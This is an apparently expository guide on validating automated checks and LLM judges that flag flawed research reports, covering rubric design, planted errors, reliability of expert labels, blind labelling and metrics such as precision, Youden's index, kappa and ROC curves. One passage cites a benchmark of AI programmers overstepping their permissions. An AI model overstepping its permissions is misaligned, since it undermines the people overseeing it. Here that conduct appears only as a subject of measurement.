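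Reference items can't show whether the criteria are right. A rule that the staff froze in March doesn't cover a kind of failure that first appears in June, so a check can follow the rule perfectly and still pass every report with that failure. The staff will eventually have to revise the criteria, and they should test each new version. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) warns that a changed rubric can pass validation on a benchmark and still shift verdicts elsewhere.

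### How finely to split criteria

Splitting one vague question into three criteria made it easier to apply, and much of the advice on criteria is to split them further. *TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI assistants, recommends independent yes-no questions because a rubric that mixes several criteria can lead to inconsistent judgements. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) cites a method that repeatedly splits coarse criteria into finer ones, which made judges more accurate on several open-ended tasks. Separate criteria also show where a judge is weak. In one test in *Autorubric* (2026), a judge's recall was 0.70 for answers that were too brief but only 0.14 for answers that were too wordy, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

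The main evidence on the other side comes from RAND, a policy research organisation. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of getting a language model to score open-ended work:

- a single rubric, with the whole scoring guide in one prompt
- metaprompting, in which a language model first rewrites the guide
- a list of items, which the model grades one at a time before adding up the results
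- criteria decomposition, in which a language model splits the guide into weighted criteria and subcriteria
- prompt optimisation, in which software called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic examples

They tested these on four expert-scored datasets: school essays, AI responses to harmful requests, answers about biology, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The error is the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so 0.10 is about half a point on the essays' 1-to-6 scale.

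The headline result is that the single rubric cut this error by 9 to 25 percentage points. However, the comparison was with weaker models that used the same single rubric, so it shows the benefit of a better model, not of a simpler method. The figures for GPT-4.1, the strongest grader in the study, allow a direct comparison of methods:

| Error, GPT-4.1 | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
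|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere. Decomposition nearly tied with it on the essays but had more than twice its error on the harmful requests. With the other four models, decomposition was worse on both datasets. Prompt optimisation usually did worse too, and Dev and colleagues suspect that it fitted the quirks of the synthetic examples. However, the three smaller models had lower errors on the biology answers when they graded one item at a time. All five models are now well out of date.

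This is a good reason not to split a sound expert rubric merely in the hope of a more accurate overall score. It is much weaker evidence against writing one criterion for each observed failure, because in the study a language model split the rubric without a list of observed failures, and the aim was to match a score on a scale. The organisation wants to know whether a particular fault is present, and authors will want to know which one.

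The choice of which text to split into claims also affects accuracy. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) tested judges on whether an answer was fully supported by a reference text, with incomplete answers counting as only partly supported. On one set of 200 questions, judges that split the answer into claims and checked each one were 7 to 16 points less accurate than judges with a single rubric. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct, and a list of those claims doesn't show what is missing. Judges that split the reference instead, and looked for each of its claims in the answer, beat the single-rubric judges by 12 to 21 points. These labels were very strict about completeness. On 60 items that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, judges that split the answer did slightly better than those with a single rubric.

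If a research report leaves an inconvenient result out of its conclusion, an evaluator that only checks the conclusion claim by claim will miss the omission. To catch it, the evaluator has to go through the results and check whether the conclusion takes account of each one.

Splitting criteria finely also produces more false alarms if a report fails whenever it breaks any one criterion. Three criteria that each wrongly flag 5% of sound reports will together flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, if their errors are independent, which is close to the 15% in the running example. Ten such criteria would flag 40%. Wang and colleagues avoid splitting complex financial tasks into single facts because that can produce more than 1,000 items, and their rubrics have 38 to 49. Those rubrics add up points, so one wrong verdict does little harm. Where a single failed criterion sends a report back, each extra criterion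 should catch enough flawed reports that the others miss to justify the sound ones it flags.

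## Choosing the reference that a check is measured against

A check's error rate is how often its verdicts differ from the reference labels, which are the verdicts that people treat as correct. In the running example, the check's detection rate of 80% is measured against the experts' verdicts.

If the experts misjudge reports, the check's measured detection rate will be wrong too. Suppose that 10% of the reports they call sound contain invented data that neither they nor the check can detect. In a normal month, the experts would call 900 of the 1,000 reports sound, and 90 of those would contain invented data. The check would then catch 80 of 190 flawed reports, or 42%, but its measured detection rate would still be 80% because the experts identified only 100 of the flawed reports.

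Besides human labels, the reference can come from errors that someone has planted in sound work, or from later outcomes such as retractions.

| Reference | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Whether the check applies a standard the way the labellers do | Whether the labellers are right |
| Planted errors | Whether the check finds a fault that is certainly there | How often it would find natural faults |
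| Later outcomes | Whether flagged work gets into trouble more often | Whether work that never got into trouble is sound |

### Planted errors

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in machine learning papers. They started with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 ICML conference, since peer-reviewed papers should contain fewer errors of their own. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, each listed a paper's main claims and, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. Fresh runs of the same model then removed errors that were invalid or looked too easy. Finally, the model searched the altered paper for the error, and the researchers discarded every error it found. Only 32% of Gemini's 4,025 errors and 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 survived. The researchers kept one error per paper from each model, which gave 713 pairs of a paper and an error.

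Five models then read the altered papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error 39.1% of the time, but its first choice was right only 9.0% of the time. The other four models listed the error between 19.8% and 35.2% of the time. All five models are more than a year old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

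The labels are very good but not perfect. People examined 59 errors planted by each model and accepted 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's as real scientific errors.

The detection rate is harder to interpret because it depends on which model planted the errors. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, which planted none, found 39.3% of Gemini's errors and 28.3% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 may have written subtler errors or filtered out more of the easy ones. Natural errors could differ from both models' errors. An author who misunderstands a method will probably make the same mistake throughout the paper, whereas a planted error may contradict a passage that the planter left unchanged. But nobody filters natural errors to remove the easy ones, so it isn't clear whether 39.1% is too high or too low as an estimate for natural errors.

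The main benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because every paper in it has a planted error. GPT-5 typically listed nine passages per paper, and it might well have listed as many for a sound one. An organisation that plants errors in its own reports can fix this by running the check on each report with and without the planted error. If the check flags both versions, it is probably reacting to something else, possibly an error already in the original that everyone had missed.

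The instructions also affect how many errors a model finds. The models in FLAWS were told to look for errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two older models reviewed 165 conference submissions and found 12.1% of the verified errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content raised this to 22.2%. A test with planted errors should therefore use exactly the prompt that the check will use in practice.

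Planted errors are most useful for rare faults. If 1% of reports contain a certain fault, the staff would have to read about 3,000 random reports to find 30 examples, but they could plant 30 directly. If the check misses most of the planted examples, it is bad at detecting that fault, but even if it finds them all, the staff still need to test it on some natural cases before relying on it.

### Later outcomes

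Withdrawals, retractions and mistakes found by readers can show that a paper was flawed. They are hard to use as labels, although they seem more objective than an expert's opinion. Xi and colleagues review earlier benchmarks built from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. Withdrawal notes often don't identify the exact error, and PubPeer comments can rest on misunderstandings. One team had people check such papers by hand and ended up with 91 clear errors in 83 papers. No equivalent evidence shows that a paper is sound, since a paper that hasn't been retracted may have had few careful readers.

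Outcomes also arrive late, often after the organisation has changed the check, the criteria or both.

A worse problem is that decisions affect which outcomes people can see. Suppose the organisation sends every flagged report back and publishes the rest. In a typical month the check flags 80 flawed reports and 135 sound ones, and the organisation publishes the other 785, of which 20 are flawed. Readers may eventually find those 20, but they never see the returned reports, so they can't discover that 135 of them were sound. The flags can also change the outcome, because an author who gets a report back may fix it, which makes a correct flag look like a false alarm. If the organisation publishes its flags instead, readers will look harder at flagged reports and find more mistakes in them, which makes the check look better than it is.

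The organisation can avoid most of this by recording the check's verdicts for a while before anyone sees or acts on them. Even then, later outcomes work better for finding misses than for estimating an error rate.

### How far human labels can be trusted

For most reports, the only available reference is someone's judgement. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested how consistent such judgements are by sending a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A larger repeat in 2021 gave much the same result.

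Each committee accepted roughly a quarter of its papers, so if both had picked at random, they would have disagreed on about three quarters of the accepted ones. They disagreed less than that, but still too much for one committee's decisions to count as the truth. A check that reproduced the first committee's decisions perfectly would seem to be wrong about half of the papers it accepted if the second committee were the reference. Citations did not settle which decisions were right. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the accepted papers.

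Experts may agree more on whether the data support a conclusion than on whether to accept a paper, because acceptance also depends on novelty and importance, about which people can reasonably differ. But reviewers also make factual mistakes. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) had 15 graduate students examine the reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2021 and 2023. It classed a criticism as misinformed if it was incorrect or rested on a false premise about the submission, and a question as misinformed if the submission already answered it. Of the criticisms, 15.2% were misinformed, as were 26.4% of the questions.

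It would therefore be a mistake to treat every criticism in old reviews as a real flaw and count a check as wrong whenever it fails to repeat one. The students' verdicts are human labels too, and in a pilot, annotators often disagreed about criticisms that mixed true and false premises. Ryu and colleagues therefore split each argument into its premises and had the students rate those separately. The organisation could similarly ask its experts to mark the sentence and figures behind each verdict, so that someone else can check the verdict.

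### Testing the experts before testing the check

If experts contradict each other, a check's score against their labels means little. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether experts agree before they test the automated judge. Two experts who did not write the standard apply it to the same items without seeing each other's labels. Their agreement has to reach 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If it doesn't, senior experts revise the standard. Once the experts agree enough, the researchers compare the judge with the final expert labels on held-out items. The judge has to score above 0.70 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

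The researchers work with Forum AI, which builds such judges, and tried the method on AI answers about the news:

| Standard | Agreement between experts (95% interval) | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| Source is state-controlled | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Answer is neutral | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

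Political lean missed the first threshold, but the researchers scored the judge on it anyway. The judge's score of 0.79 shows that it can often reproduce the labels left after a senior expert settled the disagreements, but not that another pair of experts would have produced the same labels. For state control and neutrality, the interval extends well below 0.67, so with about 150 items even a pass on the first test is uncertain.

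The order of the tests is sound, but the F1 threshold is not well justified. Goldfarb and colleagues explain it only by saying that 0.70 indicates moderate agreement for most everyday tasks. For flawed reports, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

On the validation set, the research-report check scores 160 / (160 + 15 + 20), or 0.82, and would pass. However, the F1 figures in the table are averages over all labels, weighted by how common each label is. In a normal month, when 90% of reports are sound, a check that never flags anything scores 0 on the flawed reports and 0.95 on the sound ones. Its weighted average is 0.85, so it would pass easily without catching a single flaw. The judges in the study also exceeded 0.70 on the unweighted averages, so they didn't pass this way, but the example shows that no single F1 value can be a sensible threshold for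 every task. The organisation would do better to set separate limits on missed flaws and false alarms, based on the harm each one does.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some disagreement remains even when experts are careful and the criterion is clear. For example, a report might end, "App users slept better, and readers may want to try the app." One expert reads this as a causal claim and another as a harmless suggestion, and both can defend their reading. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. If each expert has to choose one verdict, the usual combined label, often called a gold label, doesn't show that the other verdict was also acceptable.

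This can pick the wrong judge. In a made-up set of 100 reports, 80 are clear and 20 are borderline. When forced to choose, the experts give the authors the benefit of the doubt and pass all 20 borderline reports.

| | Correct on clear reports | Matches experts on borderline reports | Agreement with gold labels | Defensible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 72 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 92% | 92% |
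| Judge B | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85% | 100% |

Judge A scores better against the gold labels, although it made eight real mistakes and judge B made none. Judge B differs from the experts only in how it resolves borderline cases. Guerdan and colleagues found a similar effect with five commercial language models rating the toxicity of text. The usual validation selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for indeterminacy.

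Their remedy is to collect response sets, which means letting each rater mark every verdict that they consider reasonable. Forced choices can't provide this information afterwards. Imagine a report that 80% of experts pass and 20% fail. Perhaps 80% think that only a pass is right. Or perhaps 20% think so, while another 60% would accept either verdict and choose to pass. The recorded votes are identical in both cases. In the notation of Guerdan and colleagues, the forced choices *O* result from the raters' real views *θ* in two steps:

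*O* = *F* × *E* × *θ*

*E* describes careless errors, and *F* describes how people choose when they find several answers reasonable. Unless *F* is known, many values of *θ* fit the same *O*. For a pass/fail question, adding a third option, "either is defensible", is enough to record when a rater finds both answers reasonable.

The organisation should keep the borderline reports in its validation set but count them separately, because dropping them would mean testing the check only on easy cases. It will also have to decide whether to publish such reports or send them back. If there are many, the staff may prefer to revise the criterion.

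### The alternative annotator test

When experts disagree among themselves, it is unfair to expect a check to agree with all of them. A more reasonable comparison is with another expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a decision rule, which needs at least three human labellers and usually 50 to 100 items. For the research reports it would work like this:

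1. Set one expert aside. For each report, see how many of the remaining experts agree with the check and how many agree with the expert set aside.
2. Work out the share of reports on which the check does at least as well as that expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the check. Ties count for both.
3. The check beats the expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε.
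4. Do the same for every expert, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The check passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the lower cost of a language model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the labellers are experts, who are expensive, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The size of the allowance can decide the result. Suppose that out of 100 reports the check does better on 8, the expert does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, their shares are 88% and 92%, a gap of 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.045. With an allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.04 − 0.2) / 0.045, or about −3.6, and the check passes. With an allowance of 0.1, it is about −1.3, which isn't significant.

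In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompting, but success varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on those about shape. Those models are now old. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a model may pass because the human labellers are weak, and they ask researchers to report how well the labellers agree.

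The basic test has a more serious weakness when flaws are rare. Suppose three experts correctly label 100 random reports, ten of which are flawed. A check that never flags anything does worse than each expert on only those ten, a gap of 0.1. With an allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is about −3.3, and the useless check beats all three experts under the test. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing for rare flaws should use it or include more flawed reports.

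*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a newer test, which replaces one human label per item with the model's label and measures whether the panel's agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the experts' alpha is 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so the mixed panel's alpha must exceed 0.67 by more than sampling error. Because alpha corrects for chance, the check that never flags anything would lower the three perfect experts' alpha from 1 to about 0.47 and fail. The test also works when different people label different items.

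Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each model used the best of five prompting methods. They advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that there is little shared judgement to preserve. Even with high agreement, a pass means only that the check can stand in for one of these experts, and it would repeat any mistake they all make.

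### Labelling before seeing the verdict

Experts should label the validation reports before they see the check's verdicts. A confident verdict with a plausible explanation can sway an unsure expert, and the labels then agree with the check partly because it influenced them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, took this precaution when validating an LLM judge that decided whether AI agents had solved e-commerce tasks. Six participants labelled 100 of the agents' runs, with three people on each run. The software locked their answers before showing them the judge's verdicts and reasons, and the participants then marked whether they agreed.

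The majority blind label matched the judge's verdict on 76 of the 100 runs. After seeing the verdicts, participants agreed with the judge in 84% of their responses. This increase may not be due to the judge's influence, since the first figure counts majority votes and the second counts individual responses. There was also no control group that reconsidered its labels without seeing the verdicts, and some participants may have noticed their own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat the blind comparison as the main result.

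The blind labels show what the study could have lost. If "flawed" means that the agent failed the task, the participants called 11 runs flawed and 89 sound. The judge flagged 9 of the 11 and 22 of the 89, so its false-alarm rate was 25%. Had the participants seen the verdicts first and given way on half of those 22 runs, the measured rate would have been 11 out of 78, or 14%. The judge would have looked much better without changing at all. (Many of the 22 runs may reflect different standards, because the judge insisted on complete answers and some participants accepted broadly suitable ones.)

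Both a check's criteria and its verdicts can influence people. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had three annotators write their own rubrics for a subset of business questions and grade the answers before seeing any automated rubric or score. This tests the rubric and the grading together. The organisation has already frozen its criteria, so it needs to hide only the verdicts.

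Once the blind labels are stored, the staff can reasonably review the disagreements between the check and the experts, since some will be the experts' mistakes. But if the staff recheck only those reports, every correction will favour the check. They should also recheck a random sample of the reports on which both agree, without telling the experts which are which.

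## Measuring whether a check separates good work from bad

With a set of labelled reports, the staff can measure the check's discrimination, or how well it separates flawed reports from sound ones. The most obvious measure is accuracy (also called raw agreement), the share of reports on which the check's verdict matches the reference label. Accuracy is a poor guide to discrimination when flaws are rare.

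In a normal month the check catches 80 of the 100 flawed reports and correctly passes 765 of the 900 sound ones, so it is right about 84.5% of all reports. A program that passes every report unread is right about 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 reports are sound. Choosing by accuracy would therefore favour the program, even though it catches none of the flawed reports.

### High agreement with poor detection

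Real judges can look good for the same reason. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, so their false-alarm rates were under 4%, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge that wrongly rejected 4% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything, which would be right about 92.5% of the time.

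The best detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but also flagged 16.2% of the valid feedback. Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2%, and rejecting any item that at least four of the 14 flagged caught 30.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. If each judge had missed 75% independently, that share would have been under 2%, so the judges must have missed much of the same feedback. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well detect more.

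However, a study with newer models found a similar pattern. Some benchmarks test a language model's grammar with pairs of sentences, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. A pair is bad if native speakers don't prefer the sentence marked as acceptable. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested whether three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, could find the bad pairs among 348 English pairs. About 20 people had judged each pair, and 19 pairs were bad.

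When the models chose the more natural sentence in each pair, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7 to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But they found only 9 to 20% of the bad pairs, while one person working alone found 47%.

The person found more of the bad pairs but, judging by the published precision, also flagged about 14% of the good ones, compared with 1 to 4% for the models. This is why the person agreed with the majority less often. When the models instead rated each sentence separately, they found 38 to 52% of the bad pairs but also raised many more false alarms. On a larger Quebec French benchmark, the models that chose between sentences found 38 to 46% of the bad pairs and one person found 50%, so the gap between people and models depends a lot on the material.

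### Precision and Youden's index

A monthly count is more informative than accuracy. The check flags 80 of the 100 flawed reports, missing 20, and also flags 135 of the 900 sound ones (15%). Its precision, the share of flagged reports that are flawed, is 80 / 215, or 37%. An editor who opens a flagged report has a 37% chance of finding a flaw, compared with 10% for a report picked at random.

Youden's index, *J*, combines the two error rates into one number:

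*J* = detection rate − false-alarm rate = 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65

*J* is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that flags everything, nothing, or a random half of the reports, because such a check flags flawed and sound reports equally often. Balanced accuracy is *J* rescaled to (*J* + 1) / 2, which is 82.5% here.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend this measure in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing a judge that will compare how often different AI models misbehave. They argue that the difference a check measures is the real difference multiplied by *J*. If the share of flawed reports rose from 10% to 20%, the share that the check flags would rise from 21.5% to 28%, which is 6.5 points instead of 10. The same relation can be used to correct an overall pass rate for a check's known errors. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges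 for comparing models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

*J* is less suitable for deciding what to do with individual reports. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 items are violations. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy and F1, but A has the higher *J*, at 0.61 to 0.49. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, which is right for comparing models. But someone has to deal with each flag, and choosing A means accepting 64 more false alarms to catch 16 more violations. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does, whereas *J* weights the two errors in a fixed ratio. When 10% of reports are flawed, choosing by *J* treats one missed flaw as being as bad as nine false alarms.

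For this reason, it is best to report both error rates alongside any summary. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, tested whether judges can tell when an AI assistant misuses what it knows about a user, for example by following a preference that the user has since changed. Each of 403 scenarios had one good response and one with a planted error. Two people and several models judged the responses in 100 of the scenarios. The last two columns of this table apply their error rates to a population in which 10% of items are flawed:

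| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* | Precision at 10% flawed | Accuracy at 10% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 1% | 0.28 | 76% | 92% |
| GLM-5 | 58% | 9% | 0.49 | 42% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 11% | 0.44 | 36% | 86% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 26% | 0.42 | 23% | 73% |
| People (average) | 76% | 5.5% | 0.71 | 61% | 93% |

By accuracy, Qwen3-32B is almost as good as the people and the best of the four models. It also has the highest precision, but it misses 71% of the errors. It could be useful to someone who wants a short list of probable errors, and it would be dangerous if anyone took a pass as a sign of quality. (The detection rates are somewhat stricter than plain flagging. When a response made too little or too much use of the user's information, the judge got credit only for naming the right direction.)

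### What the base rate changes

The detection rate describes only flawed items and the false-alarm rate only sound ones, so neither depends on how many of each there are. Precision does, because it mixes the two groups. If *b* is the base rate:

precision = detection rate × *b* / (detection rate × *b* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*))

With the same check and the same two error rates, a change in the base rate alone has these effects:

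| Share of reports flawed | Flags per 1,000 reports | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | Cohen's kappa | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 84% | 82.5% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 280 | 57% | 84.0% | 80% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 215 | 37% | 84.5% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 157 | 5% | 85.0% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.65 |

The top row shows the validation set, where half of the reports are flawed. Precision there is 84%, more than twice what the editors will get, so quoting that figure to them would be misleading. If 1% of reports were flawed, the editors would open about 20 flagged reports for each real flaw.

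Cohen's kappa is a common attempt to repair raw agreement by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. At the organisation, the check flags 21.5% of reports and the experts call 10% flawed. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would be "flawed" on 0.215 × 0.10 of the reports and both "sound" on 0.785 × 0.90, which adds up to 72.8%. Kappa is the agreement above that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

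kappa = (0.845 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) ≈ 0.43

Kappa is correctly 0 for a program that never flags anything. But kappa falls as flaws get rarer, even when the check still catches the same share of flawed reports and wrongly flags the same share of sound ones. The same check may therefore have a kappa of 0.43 on one set of reports and 0.65 on another.

Some researchers respond to this by leaving kappa out. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does so because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. For rare flaws, PABAK and AC1 are worse than kappa because they can score a program that never flags anything above a useful check. PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it gives that program 0.80 and the organisation's check 0.69. AC1 gives them 0.89 and 0.79.

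A low base rate can pull kappa towards zero but never below it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for AI programmers that overstep their permissions, found that one judge's kappa was 0.85 on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds. It attributes the negative values mainly to rarity, but the numerator of kappa equals 2*b*(1 − *b*)*J*, so kappa always has the same sign as *J*. A negative kappa means that the judge flagged real violations less often than harmless behaviour. With only a few violations in the sample, this could be due to chance, but the high raw agreement is no reason to trust the judge on these two kinds.

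The gap between agreement and kappa can have other causes. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where judges choose the better of two answers or call a tie, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Most of that gap is more likely to come from leaving items that people called ties out of the agreement figure than from chance agreement of about one third, which is Norman and colleagues' explanation. At that level of chance, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the judges with about 85% agreement had kappas of 0.46 to 0.51. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only about 10 points.

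Two of the paper's other findings matter more when choosing a judge. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, whose labels concern objective correctness, so a good score on one task is weak evidence of how a judge will do on another. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated its judgements, but it had the strongest tendency of all 21 judges to favour an answer because of its position, so a check can be very consistent and still repeat the same mistakes.

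### One judge, three criteria

Within the same task, a judge can also separate good work from bad better on some criteria than on others. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied how language models respond when users want help getting around unjust or absurd rules. GPT-5.4 judged each response on three points: whether the model helped, deflected or refused; whether it considered the reasons the rule might not deserve obedience; and whether it cited some harm unrelated to the rule. Two reviewers checked 200 of these judgements.

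| Question | Kappa with first reviewer | Kappa with second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of response | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Considers the reasons against the rule | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Cites an independent harm | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The judge agreed with the reviewers on the type of response about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other (0.88). It answered yes too often on the other two questions. Kappa can't show this, because it doesn't distinguish a judge that says yes too often from one that says yes too rarely. Pattison and colleagues therefore also measured how often the judge's "no" was right. It matched the reviewers' consensus 96% of the time on the second question and 100% on the third. A "no" from the judge was useful evidence on those questions, but a "yes" needed checking.

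The share of "no" answers that are correct depends on the base rate, just as precision does. Of the reports that pass the organisation's check, 97.5% are sound, but that figure should be judged against the 90% of all reports that are sound.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many checks can produce a score as well as a verdict. An LLM judge, for example, assigns a probability to each possible answer before it gives one. The staff can then choose the threshold above which the check flags a report. A lower threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms.

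Suppose a check gives three flawed reports suspicion scores of 90, 70 and 40, and four sound reports scores of 60, 30, 20 and 10. With a threshold of 50, it flags two of the flawed reports and one of the sound ones. With a threshold of 35, it flags all three flawed reports and still only one sound report. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. *J* is a point's height on the curve above the diagonal, which is where a check that guesses at random would fall.

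The area under the curve is the chance that a random flawed report gets a higher suspicion score than a random sound one, with ties counting as half. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a flawed and a sound report. The flawed report scores higher in all but one pair, where it scores 40 and the sound report scores 60. The area is 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

For a check that gives only verdicts, the area equals balanced accuracy. In random pairs of one flawed and one sound report, the organisation's check flags only the flawed one 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time. It gives both reports the same verdict in another 29% of pairs, and these ties count as half, so the area is 0.68 + 0.145 = 0.825. A verdict alone doesn't show how sure the model was. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), using the model's probability of a "yes" instead of its verdict raised the area from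 0.582 to 0.873 for Qwen2.5 on a set of school mathematics problems.

The area depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the threshold is useless. If every score in the example were a tenth as large and the threshold stayed at 50, the check would flag nothing, but the area would still be 0.92.

Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) report an example of this in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*. They asked MedGemma-27B, a medical AI model, whether chest X-rays were normal. Its scores separated normal from abnormal images well, with an area of 0.921, yet it called every image abnormal. If "positive" means abnormal, its detection and false-alarm rates were both 100%, so *J* was 0. The researchers then used separate images to choose a new threshold, and accepted an image as normal when the model's probability of "normal"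 was above 0.005 instead of 0.5. On the test images, detection fell to 69.6% and false alarms to 5.5%, so *J* rose to 0.64.

The opposite failure also occurs. *MIRROR* (2026), another radiology system, had an area under the curve of 0.830 for a finding present in 2.7% of X-ray studies, but at the default threshold it never reported that finding in 12,000 studies.

Changing the threshold can't fix a check whose scores rank items badly, and a threshold that works on one set of items may not work on another. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the scores rank items, but it averages over all false-alarm rates, including those no organisation would tolerate. If about 1,000 good items arrive each month and staff can handle only 20 false alarms, they need to know the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of about 2%, where two checks with the same area can differ a lot.

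### Paired tests

In a paired test, the check is run on a sound item and a deliberately damaged copy, usually without labels to show which is which. The two are alike in topic, length and style, so a difference in the verdicts is probably due to the damage. Suppose the staff damage copies of 50 sound reports, and the check flags only the damaged version in 20 pairs, only the sound version in 2, both in 10 and neither in 18. The detection rate is 30/50 and the false-alarm rate is 12/50. *J* is the difference between these rates, 0.36, and comes entirely from the pairs with different verdicts, since (20 − 2) / 50 = 0.36.

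*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) used pairs of papers to test for almost exactly the fault that worries the organisation. A language model altered nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing to break the link between results and conclusions, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. Automatic reviewers then reviewed both versions. The changes had no significant effect on how critical the reviews were, how much they discussed soundness, or what scores they gave. These results are averages over reviews rather than detection rates, so some reviews may have named the fault without becoming harsher overall.

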